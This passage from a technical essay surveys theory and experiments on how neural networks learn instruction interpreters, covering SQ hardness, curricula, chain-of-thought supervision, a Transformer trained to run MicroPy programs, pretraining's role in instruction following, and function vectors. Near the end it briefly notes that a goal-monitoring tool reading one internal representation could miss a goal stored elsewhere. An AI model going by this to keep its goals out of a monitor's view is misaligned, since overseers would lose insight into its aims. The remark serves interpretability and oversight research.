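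*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that combines facts in the prompt with facts the model must already know. In one example, the model reads that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and has to answer which day John plays. To do so, it must already know that a quarterback plays football, because that fact isn't in the prompt.

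Their formal version, the k-fold composition task, uses permutations of N items. A permutation is a table that sends each item to an item, with no two items going to the same place. The prompt contains a starting item x and k permutations σ₁, …, σ_k. Another k permutations π₁, …, π_k are hidden and stay the same throughout training. The correct answer is

f(σ, x) = σ_k(π_k(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …))

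To find it, one looks up x in the first hidden table, looks up the result in the first table from the prompt, and so on through all 2k tables. The hidden tables stand for facts such as "a quarterback plays football". They can also stand for word meanings, with the prompt as a description that uses the words. A network can follow any such prompt once it has learned the meanings, but it has learned none of them when training starts.

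Wang and colleagues prove that if the training data contain only k-fold examples with their final answers, any SQ learner needs N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of at most N^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. By the usual conversion between tolerance and sample size, either the running time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k, although in principle close to N·k examples would contain enough information to identify the tables.

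A short calculation explains the exponent. Compare the correct tables with a guess in which table i agrees with the correct one on F_i of the N items. Because the tables in the prompt are random, the two sets of tables give the same answer with a probability that differs from the chance level of 1/N by

(1 − 1/N) × (F₁ − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (F_k − 1)/(N − 1)

A correct table contributes a factor of 1. A random table agrees with the correct one on one item on average, so its factor is either zero or typically about 1/(N − 1) in size.

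For ten items and sixteen hidden tables, the typical correlation between a random guess and the truth is about 5 × 10^−16, although the tables contain only about 350 bits. A learner that knew fifteen of the tables could easily work out the last one, because improving its guess would visibly improve the answers. But a learner that knows none gets almost no benefit from correcting one table, because the correlation is still a product of the other fifteen small factors.

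Shorter compositions avoid this problem. When an example involves only one hidden table, nothing else can hide the effect of correcting that table. Wang and colleagues therefore train a Transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers in stages, on compositions of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k. They use a version of the task in which a composition can start at any of the k positions, so the short examples cover all the hidden tables. In the first stage, the first layer learns these tables. Each later layer learns to join two compositions computed by the layer below, doubling the length.

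Wang and colleagues prove that this curriculum succeeds with a number of examples polynomial in N and k. The examples don't have to be presented in order, either. If training mixes all the lengths from the start, a layer gets almost no useful gradient until the layer below has learned its part, so the network still learns the short compositions first. The proof applies to a simplified Transformer that has only attention layers, with some weights fixed in advance to suit the task.

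They also trained a standard Transformer on 4-fold compositions. It failed to learn the task from 4-fold examples alone, but succeeded when its 100,000 training examples were a mixture of compositions of length 1, 2 and 4. Each example gave only a final answer, without the intermediate steps.

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar advantage on a small parity task with three secret bits out of eight. Training on gradually deeper problems, or with gradually fewer hints, needed far fewer examples than direct fine-tuning.

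### Commands with unknown effects

In the composition task, each position has its own hidden table. Most languages are more regular, since a command like "left" has the same effect wherever it occurs. A semiautomaton is a simple model of such a language. It has N states, a set of letters, and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and letter. Each letter acts as a command, and a word is a sequence of letters. The task is to predict the final state from the starting state and the word.

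*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning a semiautomaton with an unknown transition rule is hard for statistical query (SQ) learners, even if the words and starting states are uniformly random. In the paper's construction, each letter is assigned a pair of states and either swaps them or does nothing. A coin flip decides which when the machine is built. Suppose two such machines with N states start in the same state and read the same random word of T letters. With high probability over the coin flips, the chance that they finish in the same state is within (1 − 1/(2N))^T of 1/N.

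This difference falls below 1/N! once the words are long enough, and the construction gives N! different machines. The alphabet size has to grow in proportion to N³ ln N and the word length in proportion to N² ln N. With the explicit constants, 20 states require about 490,000 letters in the alphabet and words about 1,700 letters long. An SQ learner with a tolerance of 0.001 would need at least 64 billion queries.

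Half a million commands for a system with twenty states is far from any realistic command language. Giapitzakis and colleagues leave open whether smaller alphabets are also hard, and say the class may become learnable when both the alphabet and the words are small enough. Each command is also very simple. One-letter words would show directly whether a letter swaps its two states, so the hardness comes from seeing only the result of a long random sequence. Giapitzakis and colleagues suggest a curriculum or reinforcement learning as possible ways around this.

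Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove that shorter problems do help with semiautomata. In their first setting, the learner can query the state after any number of steps, and each query uses one label. Labeling every step of a T-step computation takes at least on the order of T labels. Their algorithm instead divides long problems into shorter ones, learns to solve those and combines the solutions. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

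In Rajaraman and colleagues' second setting, the learner starts with a model that already solves short problems with reasonable probability, and the only feedback is whether a proposed final state is correct. This model may be exponentially unlikely to solve a full-length problem by luck. They show that the learner can still solve full-length problems by composing the model's short predictions. Their analysis assumes that the learner can efficiently find a transition rule that fits any set of observed single steps.

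In the comparison between training each goal separately and training one interpreter, C(I) can therefore be exponential in the length of a list or instruction, even though I has a very short program. A network that must learn a language only from long, complicated statements and their final results faces the same barrier as one that must find a secret parity. But developers choose the training data, and a developer who can produce correct answers for long instructions can usually produce them for short ones too. For k-fold composition, adding short examples provably reduces C(I) to a polynomial. An interpreter would be much harder to train for a language in which words had no detectable effect except in long combinations, because there would be no easier examples to add.

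## Learning an interpreter from worked steps

To find the parity of the listed lights, a person goes down the list and keeps track of whether the count so far is even or odd. A network can learn the same procedure through step supervision, where each training example contains the intermediate results as well as the final answer. The network learns to produce each result from the text before it, so gradient descent only has to find the rule that leads from one line of the working to the next, rather than the whole interpreter at once.

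### A rule on three bits

As before, s_i is 1 if light i is on the list, and x_i is 1 if light i is lit. Let r_i be the running parity after the first i lights, written as 0 for even and 1 for odd, with r₀ = 0. Then

r_i = r_(i−1) XOR (s_i AND x_i)

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The running parity flips when a light is both listed and lit, and otherwise stays the same. Since the new value depends on three bits, eight cases cover everything that can happen:

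| Parity so far | Listed? | Lit? | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the last light, the interpreter outputs the running parity. The same eight rows work for all 2^n lists and for any number of lights.

The statistical obstacle disappears as well. With a hundred lights, the final answer's correlation with any parity of the input bits is only 2^(−100) in size. Correlations within a single step are much larger. If the list and the lights are random, r_i equals r_(i−1) three times out of four, which is a correlation of 1/2. Whether the parity flips at step i also has a correlation of 1/2 in size with s_i alone and with x_i alone. A learner that doesn't know which bits matter at step i can therefore test the few hundred positions in the text one at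 a time, and on the order of a thousand examples are enough to find the right ones.

Learning the table itself takes even less data. One worked example with a hundred random lights contains each row about a dozen times, so it almost always contains the complete rule. But a network that has learned all eight rows perfectly can still apply them to the wrong bits, because at every step it also has to find the current s_i, x_i and r_(i−1) in the text, as reliably at step 100 as at step 3.

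### Gradient descent with and without the steps

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that worked steps make this difference for a Transformer trained by gradient descent. The target is the parity of a secret set of k out of d bits, where k is a power of two. The steps multiply the relevant bits, written as ±1, in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. This takes k − 1 multiplications, and the last one gives the answer.

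Without the intermediate values, the problem is hard when k grows in proportion to d. Kim and Suzuki consider any method that works from slightly inaccurate gradients of the loss on final answers, where an adversary may choose the errors, as in the SQ model. With exponentially many training examples, such a method needs more than polynomially many steps to do noticeably better than a network that always outputs zero. This theorem covers a finite training set, unlike earlier ones of its kind, which concerned averages over the whole data distribution. The guarantee is weaker for training sets of polynomial size, because two different parities are not exactly uncorrelated on a limited sample.

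With the intermediate values, one gradient update is enough. The network needs slightly more than d² examples and a suitably large learning rate. It has a single layer and runs repeatedly, adding one value to the working each time. Before training, its attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer takes in earlier parts of its input, gives equal weight to all earlier positions. The gradient for these weights contains averages over the data of products such as

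x_m · x_a · x_b

where x_m is the value the network should produce next. If x_m is the product of x_a and x_b, this expression is always 1. For other pairs it is as often −1 as 1, so its average is close to zero. The two correct positions therefore receive a gradient of order 1/d², and all others receive a much smaller one. A single large step moves the attention onto the correct pair. A fixed function then turns the average of the two bits into their product, since the average is 1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ.

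Counting the candidates also shows why this works. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, but each step of the working identifies one pair of bits, and there are only 2,016 pairs.

In this proof, training supplies the correct earlier values at every step, a method called teacher forcing. Kim and Suzuki also prove a version in which the network continues from its own earlier values. This version takes log₂ k updates, one for each round of the tournament, because a round gives no useful gradient until the network computes the previous round correctly. It needs a filter that blanks out later rounds until the earlier ones are correct, and it rounds the weights to whole numbers after each update. Training still compares every intermediate value with the correct one.

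The experiments used 64-bit inputs, 100,000 examples and parities of 8, 16 and 32 bits. On the 32-bit parity, a network trained on final answers alone soon produced values near zero for every input, and extra layers did not help. A network trained on its own steps without the filter made fewer errors on the steps, but its final answers never improved. Teacher forcing solved the problem, and so did training on the network's own steps with the filter.

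Whoever writes out the correct products for a secret parity must already know which bits belong to it, so the steps reveal the secret piece by piece. This isn't a problem for an interpreter, because the developer already knows how to read a list of lights, and a program of a few lines can write out the running parity for any list and any pattern of lights. The developer can use worked steps to state the rule for reading the list, which was itself an unstated target when training used only final answers.

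The network can eventually stop writing the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a Transformer with log₂ k layers on the same tournament. In the first stage, the network gets all the intermediate values. Each later stage replaces the earliest remaining round with zeros, so another layer has to compute those values internally. After log₂ k stages, each with one gradient update and slightly more than n² fresh examples, the network computes the parity of k out of n bits in a single pass.

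Huang and colleagues tested this with four layers and a parity of 16 out of 30 bits. There are about 145 million ways to choose the 16 bits. Each time they removed some of the steps from the training data, the loss jumped and then fell back to nearly zero. The final network answered every validation example correctly without writing any intermediate values. The architecture helps considerably, since they fix in advance which layer handles which round, though not which bits are relevant. Still, gradient descent can evidently reach weights that compute a dense parity directly if the training data includes steps that are later removed, which it does not do when trained on final answers alone.

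### One function applied many times

Parity is a single task, but an interpreter has to handle many. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) give a general account in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. Their basic object is a next-token generator f, a function that takes any string of symbols and returns one more symbol. One applies f to an input, appends the result to the string, and repeats the process for T steps in total. The last symbol is the answer. A language model produces text in the same way, with the same weights at every step.

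A learner might receive only inputs and answers, or the whole string. Learning from the whole string is computationally much easier, because a run of T steps splits into T ordinary examples, each a partial string and the symbol that comes next. Any efficient method for fitting f to such examples therefore also learns the complete T-step task. A learner given only inputs and answers also has to guess the T − 1 hidden symbols.

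Joshi and colleagues prove that this can make an easy problem intractable. In their example, each new bit depends on whether a weighted sum of the last d bits exceeds a threshold. Linear programming finds suitable weights efficiently when the steps are given, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn the task from the answers alone. This result is broader than an SQ lower bound because it does not assume that the learner works with averages.

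They also construct a class of generators that covers all computation. Each generator imitates a Turing machine, which moves along a tape, reads and writes symbols, and changes between S internal states. One symbol of the output records one step of the machine: its new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. To produce the next symbol, the generator

1. adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's position,
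2. looks for the most recent symbol written at that position, and
3. looks up the current state and that symbol in the machine's table of rules.

Only the table differs from machine to machine. The learner performs the first two operations on every partial string in the training data and copies what came next into the table. Joshi and colleagues point out that attention suits both operations, since one averages over the past and the other searches it for a match.

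A table for S states has 3S entries, because the machine can read a 0, a 1 or a blank. A table for 20 states has 60 entries, each with 120 possible values. For a table of this size, Joshi and colleagues' general bound gives about 58,000 worked examples for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. This number depends on the length of the machine's program and not on how many steps it runs. In an earlier theory by Eran Malach, every step could have its own function, and the number of examples had to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

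In this case, final answers would be just as informative, because the bound of 58,000 examples also applies to them. But the learner would have to find the right table among roughly 10^125 possible tables without seeing any of its entries in use.

The important members of this class for an instruction interpreter are the universal machines, which read a program and its input from the tape and run the program. A universal machine therefore computes I(d, x) for descriptions d in its own code. Some universal machines have two symbols and fewer than 20 states, so a table of 60 entries can hold one. The 1% error rate applies only to inputs like those in training, but once the training runs have used all 60 entries, the learner has the complete table and can run every program correctly, including programs much longer than any in the data.

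For infinite classes, such as those with real-valued weights, Joshi and colleagues' bound on the number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension and to the logarithm of T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) remove the dependence on T in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, although their constant can be much larger. They also show that without the steps, the number of examples needed can grow with T at essentially any rate from zero to linear.

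In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) reach the best possible number of examples for binary symbols with a simple method. They train several generators on random resamples of the data and have them vote on every symbol. A single generator that fits all the training steps can still make a mistake somewhere in a long run, and for some classes this makes the number of examples grow with the logarithm of the run length T. The vote is correct throughout the run as long as most generators are right at each step, even if different generators fail at different steps. For runs of 10,000 steps and 99% confidence, 21 generators are enough.

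These results measure data in worked examples, and each example still contains T steps that someone or something has to write down. They also assume a learner that can find a generator consistent with the data, and do not prove that gradient descent on a Transformer will find one.

### Forty templates for addition

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves such a result for gradient descent on a much simpler network with one hidden layer. The paper divides the current state of a computation into small blocks of bits. A template is a rule that sets particular bits in the next state if a block contains a particular pattern. The network trains only on individual templates, never on a complete calculation. To run an algorithm, one feeds the network the current state, rounds its outputs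 to 0 or 1, and feeds them back in.

For binary addition, some blocks hold a pair of bits to be added and others hold a carry. The network alternates between adding pairs and passing carries to the next position, and it finishes after at most two rounds per bit. Adding two 10-bit numbers takes 40 templates, four for each position. These 40 training examples cover all 4^10 (slightly more than a million) possible inputs.

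The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, where the effect of training has an exact formula. Their average prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Because Back de Luca and colleagues encode the templates as mutually perpendicular vectors, templates that match the current state get a positive weight and all others get a small negative weight or none. An output bit is correct if few enough non-matching templates would also set it. For addition, the limit is four and the number is never more than one. Single networks vary around the average, so the method averages many of them. The number of networks needed grows at most with the square of the bit length for addition and multiplication.

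The same proof covers the instruction "subtract and branch if negative", which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is below zero. This instruction is Turing-complete, which means that programs made from it alone can express any computation. A network that executes it exactly is therefore an interpreter that takes such programs as part of its input.

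These templates are tied to positions, unlike the rule for the running parity. The network learns separately how to add the third pair of bits and the fourth, and it has no templates for an eleventh. Adding memory adds inputs to the network, so the developer has to train a new one. Someone also has to break the algorithm into templates and encode them so that they don't interfere with each other. Back de Luca and colleagues leave open whether exact learning is still possible when examples overlap or when the network has to work out the basic instructions from partial records of a computation.

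### A small Transformer that runs programs

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary methods to train a standard Transformer to interpret MicroPy, a small Turing-complete language they designed. MicroPy has procedures, conditionals, recursion and objects whose attributes can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so a program that adds two numbers has to define operations such as XOR from conditionals and apply them bit by bit.

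The prompt contains the definitions of the procedures and an expression to evaluate, so the program is the description d. The network then writes out the evaluation in small steps. Each step either retrieves something, such as the current value of a variable, or rewrites an expression by a fixed rule. For example, one rule replaces a conditional with its first branch when the test is true. MicroPy has only a few such rules, and a network that has learned all of them can in principle run any program that fits in its context.

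Long computations would soon fill the context if the network kept every step. Xu and colleagues therefore use a method called PENCIL. The network still computes every step, but an ordinary program deletes the working of each finished sub-calculation and keeps only its result. The text the network has to process then grows with the memory the computation needs, not with its running time.

Xu and colleagues trained the network on random, meaningless programs with at most 128 lines of working each. One generator sampled whole programs, and another targeted situations that random programs would rarely reach, such as a variable lookup inside several nested calls. The network had 59.5 million weights, tiny by current standards. It trained for about a week on eight graphics processors and processed about 5 × 10^11 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This gives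 a measured value for C(I), the one-time training needed to learn a universal interpreter, at least for a language designed to be easy to learn.

They tested it on 252 runs of programs that people had written:

| Task | Size of inputs | Runs | Longest run, in lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | 2–10 bits | 9 | 422 |
| Flipping bits | 2–10 bits | 9 | 572 |
| Addition | 2–10 bits | 9 | 2,365 |
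| Multiplication | 2–10 bits | 9 | 7,552 |
| Checking a solution to a logic puzzle | 2–4 variables | 36 | 628 |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 2–4 variables | 180 | 5,020 |

The logic puzzles are small cases of satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions. The network got every token right in the roughly 225,000 lines. The longest run was about 60 times as long as the longest program in training.

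This kind of length generalization depends on PENCIL. The individual inputs never exceeded about 2,200 tokens, and the network had trained on inputs of up to 4,096, so a long run is a series of short problems like those it trained on. Without the deletions, many of the test programs would have exceeded the 4,096-token limit before they finished. The network still can't run a program that needs to hold more than this in memory at once.

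The result is strong evidence that gradient descent can learn a universal instruction interpreter from worked steps. Qiu and colleagues had to set the weights by hand, and an automated search produced the Lag-system prompt for Llama 4. Here, ordinary training produced the weights, and people wrote the test programs in a readable language. The evidence is limited to one training run and six kinds of program. A short MicroPy program could compute the running parity of listed lights with the XOR and AND procedures that the addition program already uses, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

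### Which cases the training data must cover

In one test of incomplete training data, Xu and colleagues trained a network only on programs in which every procedure had at least one argument. The network then had to run a program that called a procedure without arguments. It made seven wrong token predictions in 3,544 lines, all at those calls, and the program failed.

The other omission was long lists. In one step of a test program, the network had to copy a list of 52 changes to the program's state, longer than any such list in that version's training data. It copied the first 107 tokens correctly, named the wrong object, then copied the remaining two hundred or so tokens correctly. The output was well formed, so the error could not be detected from the output alone. After Xu and colleagues added both kinds of missing case to the training data, the network handled them correctly.

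They could add these cases because they had designed the language and could list its forms. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask how much coverage is enough when nobody picks the cases deliberately. In their model, a task consists of T steps, each of which is one of D operations, so there are D^T tasks. They prove that about D · ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks are enough to learn all D^T tasks with 98% probability, given enough examples of each training task.

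The logarithm comes from a counting argument. A random training task uses a particular operation at a particular step with probability 1/D. The chance that none of n random tasks includes this combination is at most e^(−n/D), which equals 1/(100DT) when n = D · ln(100DT). There are DT combinations of an operation and a step, so the chance that training misses any of them is at most 1%. The other 1% of the failure probability allows for mistakes in recognizing which operations a new task uses. Each additional step multiplies the number of possible tasks by D but adds only D combinations for training to cover.

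In their main experiment, a task is a secret parity of k out of d bits, and the working is again a running parity. Each step combines the previous result with one more secret bit, so there are d possible operations per step. The prompt contains worked examples of one parity, and the Transformer has to write the working for a new input. With d = 15 and k = 7, there are 6,435 parities. After training on about 122 of them, the network was more than 95% accurate on the rest. Roughly the same number of training tasks was enough for every k from 3 to 7.

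Without the worked steps, the same approach failed even on parities of 2 out of 10 bits. There are only 45 of these, but accuracy on new ones stayed close to chance no matter how many of the others the network had trained on.

Abedsoltan and colleagues found the same pattern for arithmetic expressions that apply a sequence of additions and multiplications. A few hundred training tasks were enough for a class of more than 33 million. They also tried chains of translations, such as translating "butterfly" from English to French, then to German and back to French. For these chains, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, which is faster than the theory predicts. They suspect this is because small errors accumulate along the chain.

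Abedsoltan and colleagues tested which combinations matter by leaving some tasks out of training. With parities of 3 out of 10 bits, they removed every training task that contained both bit 4 and bit 6. The network still reached 96.2% accuracy on the missing tasks, because it had trained on tasks that used each of these bits without the other. They then removed only the tasks in which bit 5 was the second of the three secret bits. The network had trained on tasks with bit 5 as the first or third bit, and on tasks with every other possible second bit, but its accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6%, about chance.

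The network evidently had not learned one lookup rule that works at every step, even though it used the same weights throughout and a person would see looking up bit 5 as the same operation each time. Joshi and colleagues' learner has such a rule built in and only has to learn the machine's table. For a trained Transformer, the eight rows of the running parity therefore cover every list of every length only if the training data or the format of the working also makes the lookup the same at every step. MicroPy partly does this by placing the expression being evaluated at the end of the text.

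In these parity experiments, nobody states the task in words or code, so the network has to infer the secret bits from worked examples in the prompt. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity, and these could read off the secret bit for each step with 91% to 100% accuracy, so the network seems to identify the operation before carrying it out. If the prompt listed the bits, the network wouldn't have to infer them, but it would still have to learn how to use the list at every step.

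### From programs to goals in natural language

A MicroPy interpreter with enough context can serve any goal whose correct behavior someone can write as a program. The network does not learn the goal itself, so no property of the goal, such as containing a dense parity, makes learning harder. Within these bounds, the SQ barrier restricts how the interpreter can learn its rules, not which goals it can serve, and worked steps overcome that restriction.

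The names in a MicroPy program are arbitrary symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and the prompt defines every procedure down to a handful of basic operations. Natural language instructions also depend on meanings from outside the prompt. A request to keep a patient comfortable does not define "patient" or "comfortable", so an interpreter has to know these words already, just as a network in the k-fold composition task has to know the hidden tables. Xu and colleagues suggest that whatever helps Transformers learn a programming language may also help them learn how phrases combine in natural language, but this is a conjecture because their experiments contain no natural language.

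Worked steps are also harder to produce for English than for MicroPy. A conventional interpreter can generate correct worked steps for an unlimited number of random MicroPy programs. No such interpreter exists for English, so people have to write or select worked examples of how to carry out an instruction, and they can only do this for instructions they understand. Natural language also has no complete list of forms that a developer could check the training data against, as Xu and colleagues did for calls without arguments.

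There is often more than one correct way to carry out an instruction. Xu and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict individual steps. The model wrote its own version of the evaluator in Python and got 72.6% of 996 steps exactly right, with errors where its version differed from the original. As they point out, a model with tools could easily solve the underlying arithmetic problems, so the score measures agreement with one way of writing the steps. For a goal in natural language, any steps that lead to the right behavior will do, which makes the goal easier to satisfy but the steps harder to check.

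Finally, many goal descriptions state a result and leave the method open, whereas the MicroPy program for logic puzzles spells out how to find values that meet the conditions: set the first variable to true, continue with the others, and try false if that fails. With four variables, there are at most 16 combinations, and the longest run took about 5,000 lines. With 30 variables, the same program might have to try about a billion combinations. In that case, even an interpreter that executed every step correctly would not reach an answer in a reasonable time. The goal of making paperclips leaves the method open, so a perfect interpreter for programs could pursue it only after someone, or some other part of the agent, had worked out a method.

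## Which descriptions language models can parse and act on

Language models carry out English instructions on most subjects, even though no program defines English the way one defines MicroPy. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, usually beginning with instruction tuning, which trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Before post-training, a model tends to continue a text instead of answering it. For example, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, it might add a request for a cake recipe.

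One might expect the model to learn its instruction interpreter from these pairs. Several experiments suggest that pretraining has already supplied most of it.

### Training without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, took about a thousand instruction–response pairs, deleted the instructions and trained two pretrained models on the responses alone. The models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, have about 7 billion weights each. With the instruction replaced by an empty string, the loss is

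−(average of log p(response | empty string))

Reassigning the responses to different instructions doesn't change this number, so the network can't learn from the examples which response belongs to which instruction. A few responses begin by restating the instruction, but removing these restatements hardly changed the result for OLMo.

Hewitt and colleagues then compared each model with an instruction-tuned version of itself on a standard set of requests, and another language model judged the results. Two equally good models would each win half the time. The untuned Llama model won 2.4% of the comparisons, and the one trained on responses alone won 43.3%. For OLMo, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

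The untuned models could already match instructions with responses. Given an instruction, the pretrained Llama model assigned a higher probability to the response paired with it than to a good response to another instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. The untuned model probably fails to answer because it gives other kinds of text a higher probability than either response.

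Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on data from a single narrow task, in a format that is wrong for most requests. The table gives these models' win rates against the instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short requests for Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
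| Poems with given titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes for named dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on code, mathematics, poems or recipes gave more or less reasonable answers when asked how US states got their names, but the model trained on chess produced a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with the same few moves.

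Even three handwritten rules had a similar effect without any training. They make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repeated words, and change the probabilities of fifteen words and symbols. Together they raised the untuned Llama model's win rate to 24.4%, although none contains information about what an instruction means.

These results would be less surprising if the pretraining data had included instruction tuning examples. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and its results were similar to Llama's. Still, ordinary web text contains many questions followed by answers.

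An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained four newer models on responses alone, using three datasets of 1,000 to 52,000 responses. Human evaluators accepted 84% of the responses from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and 90% of those from a version with 9 billion. In another experiment, they added refusals to the training responses but left out the dangerous requests being refused. With enough of these refusals, the models refused dangerous requests almost as often as models trained on both the requests and the refusals. To do this, a model must already be able to recognize which requests it should refuse.

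### What post-training adds

In a later study, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how much information it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using that model's weights. Nobody can compute this minimum length, so they built programs containing compressed training examples, weight changes or prompts, and used the lengths of these programs as upper bounds on it.

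One of their tasks was IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check. The best score they could reach with the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model was 26.6% starting from random weights and 68.5% starting from pretrained weights. The 68.5% score required a program of about 3 megabytes, whereas pretraining uses terabytes of text. With the developers' post-trained version, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

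In the earlier comparison, then, pretraining accounts for most of C(I), and post-training makes the interpreter easy to use. Post-training may do more than that, since it also raised the best IFEval score of another model, SmolLM3, from 49.6% to 70.5%. However, both models' post-training data included IFEval training examples, which could explain part of post-training's effect.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports a similar finding about tracking objects in a story. Instruction tuning improved OLMo 2 models' answers to open questions by up to 52 percentage points, but not their performance on an implicit test of the same ability. The models could still track objects that had made-up names.

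People may have acquired their instruction interpreter in a similar way. They can often perform a new task correctly on the first attempt after hearing the rules, whereas macaques need many trials to learn even simple associations. Kumar (2026) proposes in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* that evolution gave people a bias toward treating language as instructions, and compares this to instruction tuning. Pretraining may be a better comparison than instruction tuning if it supplies most of a language model's interpreter.

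None of these experiments explains how pretraining gets past the SQ barrier for languages with unknown words. A plausible explanation is that ordinary text mixes easy examples with hard ones. Most words in common use appear in captions, definitions and short questions as well as long documents, so a network can learn what a word contributes without first understanding everything around it. The k-fold composition theorem shows that such a mixture can be enough in a simplified setting, but no theorem covers pretraining on real text.

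### Why a universal model can still misread an instruction

The system prompt that makes Llama 4 apply all 1,857 rules of the universal Lag system contains instructions in natural language. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a prompt exists for every computable behavior, and that when a model fails at a task, one can in principle blame the prompt. This might seem to settle which descriptions the model can act on. But if M(p, x) is the model's output for prompt p and situation x, there are two different claims:

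- **Universality:** for every computable function f, there is some prompt p such that M(p, x) = f(x) for every x, once x is in a suitable code.
- **Understanding:** for the particular description d that a person has written, M(d, x) = f_d(x) for every x.

Universality doesn't restrict the prompt p, which can be a long program in an unreadable code. To understand the description d, a model has to work with d itself as the prompt. Otherwise someone has to translate d into a prompt that works, and the universality proof doesn't include that translation.

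A model could take "second from the left" to mean "second from the right" and still apply every rule of the Lag system, so it would be universal. A longer prompt that spells out where to start counting might make it choose the correct object, but a user who writes only the short phrase would get the wrong one.

The proof also depends on a finite check, and Lewandowski and colleagues chose the text that stands for each symbol in it. Passing all 1,857 cases does not show how a model would handle words that do not occur in them. Lewandowski and colleagues describe post-training as shifting the work of finding a suitable prompt away from the user.

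### The same task in words and in examples

A user can ask a model for the capital of Egypt, or list Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago and then write "Egypt". The model might turn both prompts into the same internal representation of the task and act on it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shared representation in models with up to 8 billion weights, using about 50 simple tasks.

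They used a method called function vectors, which works with attention heads, the many small units that make up the attention in each layer of a Transformer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Average each head's output over prompts that state the task and that the model answers correctly.
2. Give the model an uninformative prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
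3. Select the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

Adding a function vector to a model's internal activity can make the model perform the task the vector represents without being told what to do. Vectors derived from written instructions raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

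Instructions and examples mostly led to different heads. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 models. This overlap is small but much larger than chance, since two random sets from the 1,024 heads in an 8-billion-weight model would share 0.4 on average. Using both vectors usually worked better than using either one, although in some models doubling a single vector helped about as much.

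Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out that instructions and examples share a representation their method misses. In the shared heads, activity from instructions and examples was more similar in later layers, so the two may partly converge. They also added vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding pretrained models. In three cases, the pretrained model then nearly matched the post-trained one's accuracy. Those pretrained models could evidently do the tasks when given the right vector, but were worse at producing it from an instruction.

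An instruction interpreter is a single function of d and x even if it contains several mechanisms for turning descriptions into behavior. But the network may represent the same goal in different places depending on how the user expresses it. A model that acts correctly on a written goal may then fail when the prompt gives the same goal through examples, and a tool that monitors goals by reading one representation could miss a goal represented elsewhere.

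### Rare phrases and combined tasks

When a language model gives a bad answer, it can be hard to tell whether it misread the request or could not carry it out. The difference is sometimes easier to see with a robot. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) tested a robot on picking up an object or placing one in a container, in scenes with several choices. The follow score is the share of trials in which the robot touched only the object or container named in the instruction. The success rate is the share in which it also completed the movement.

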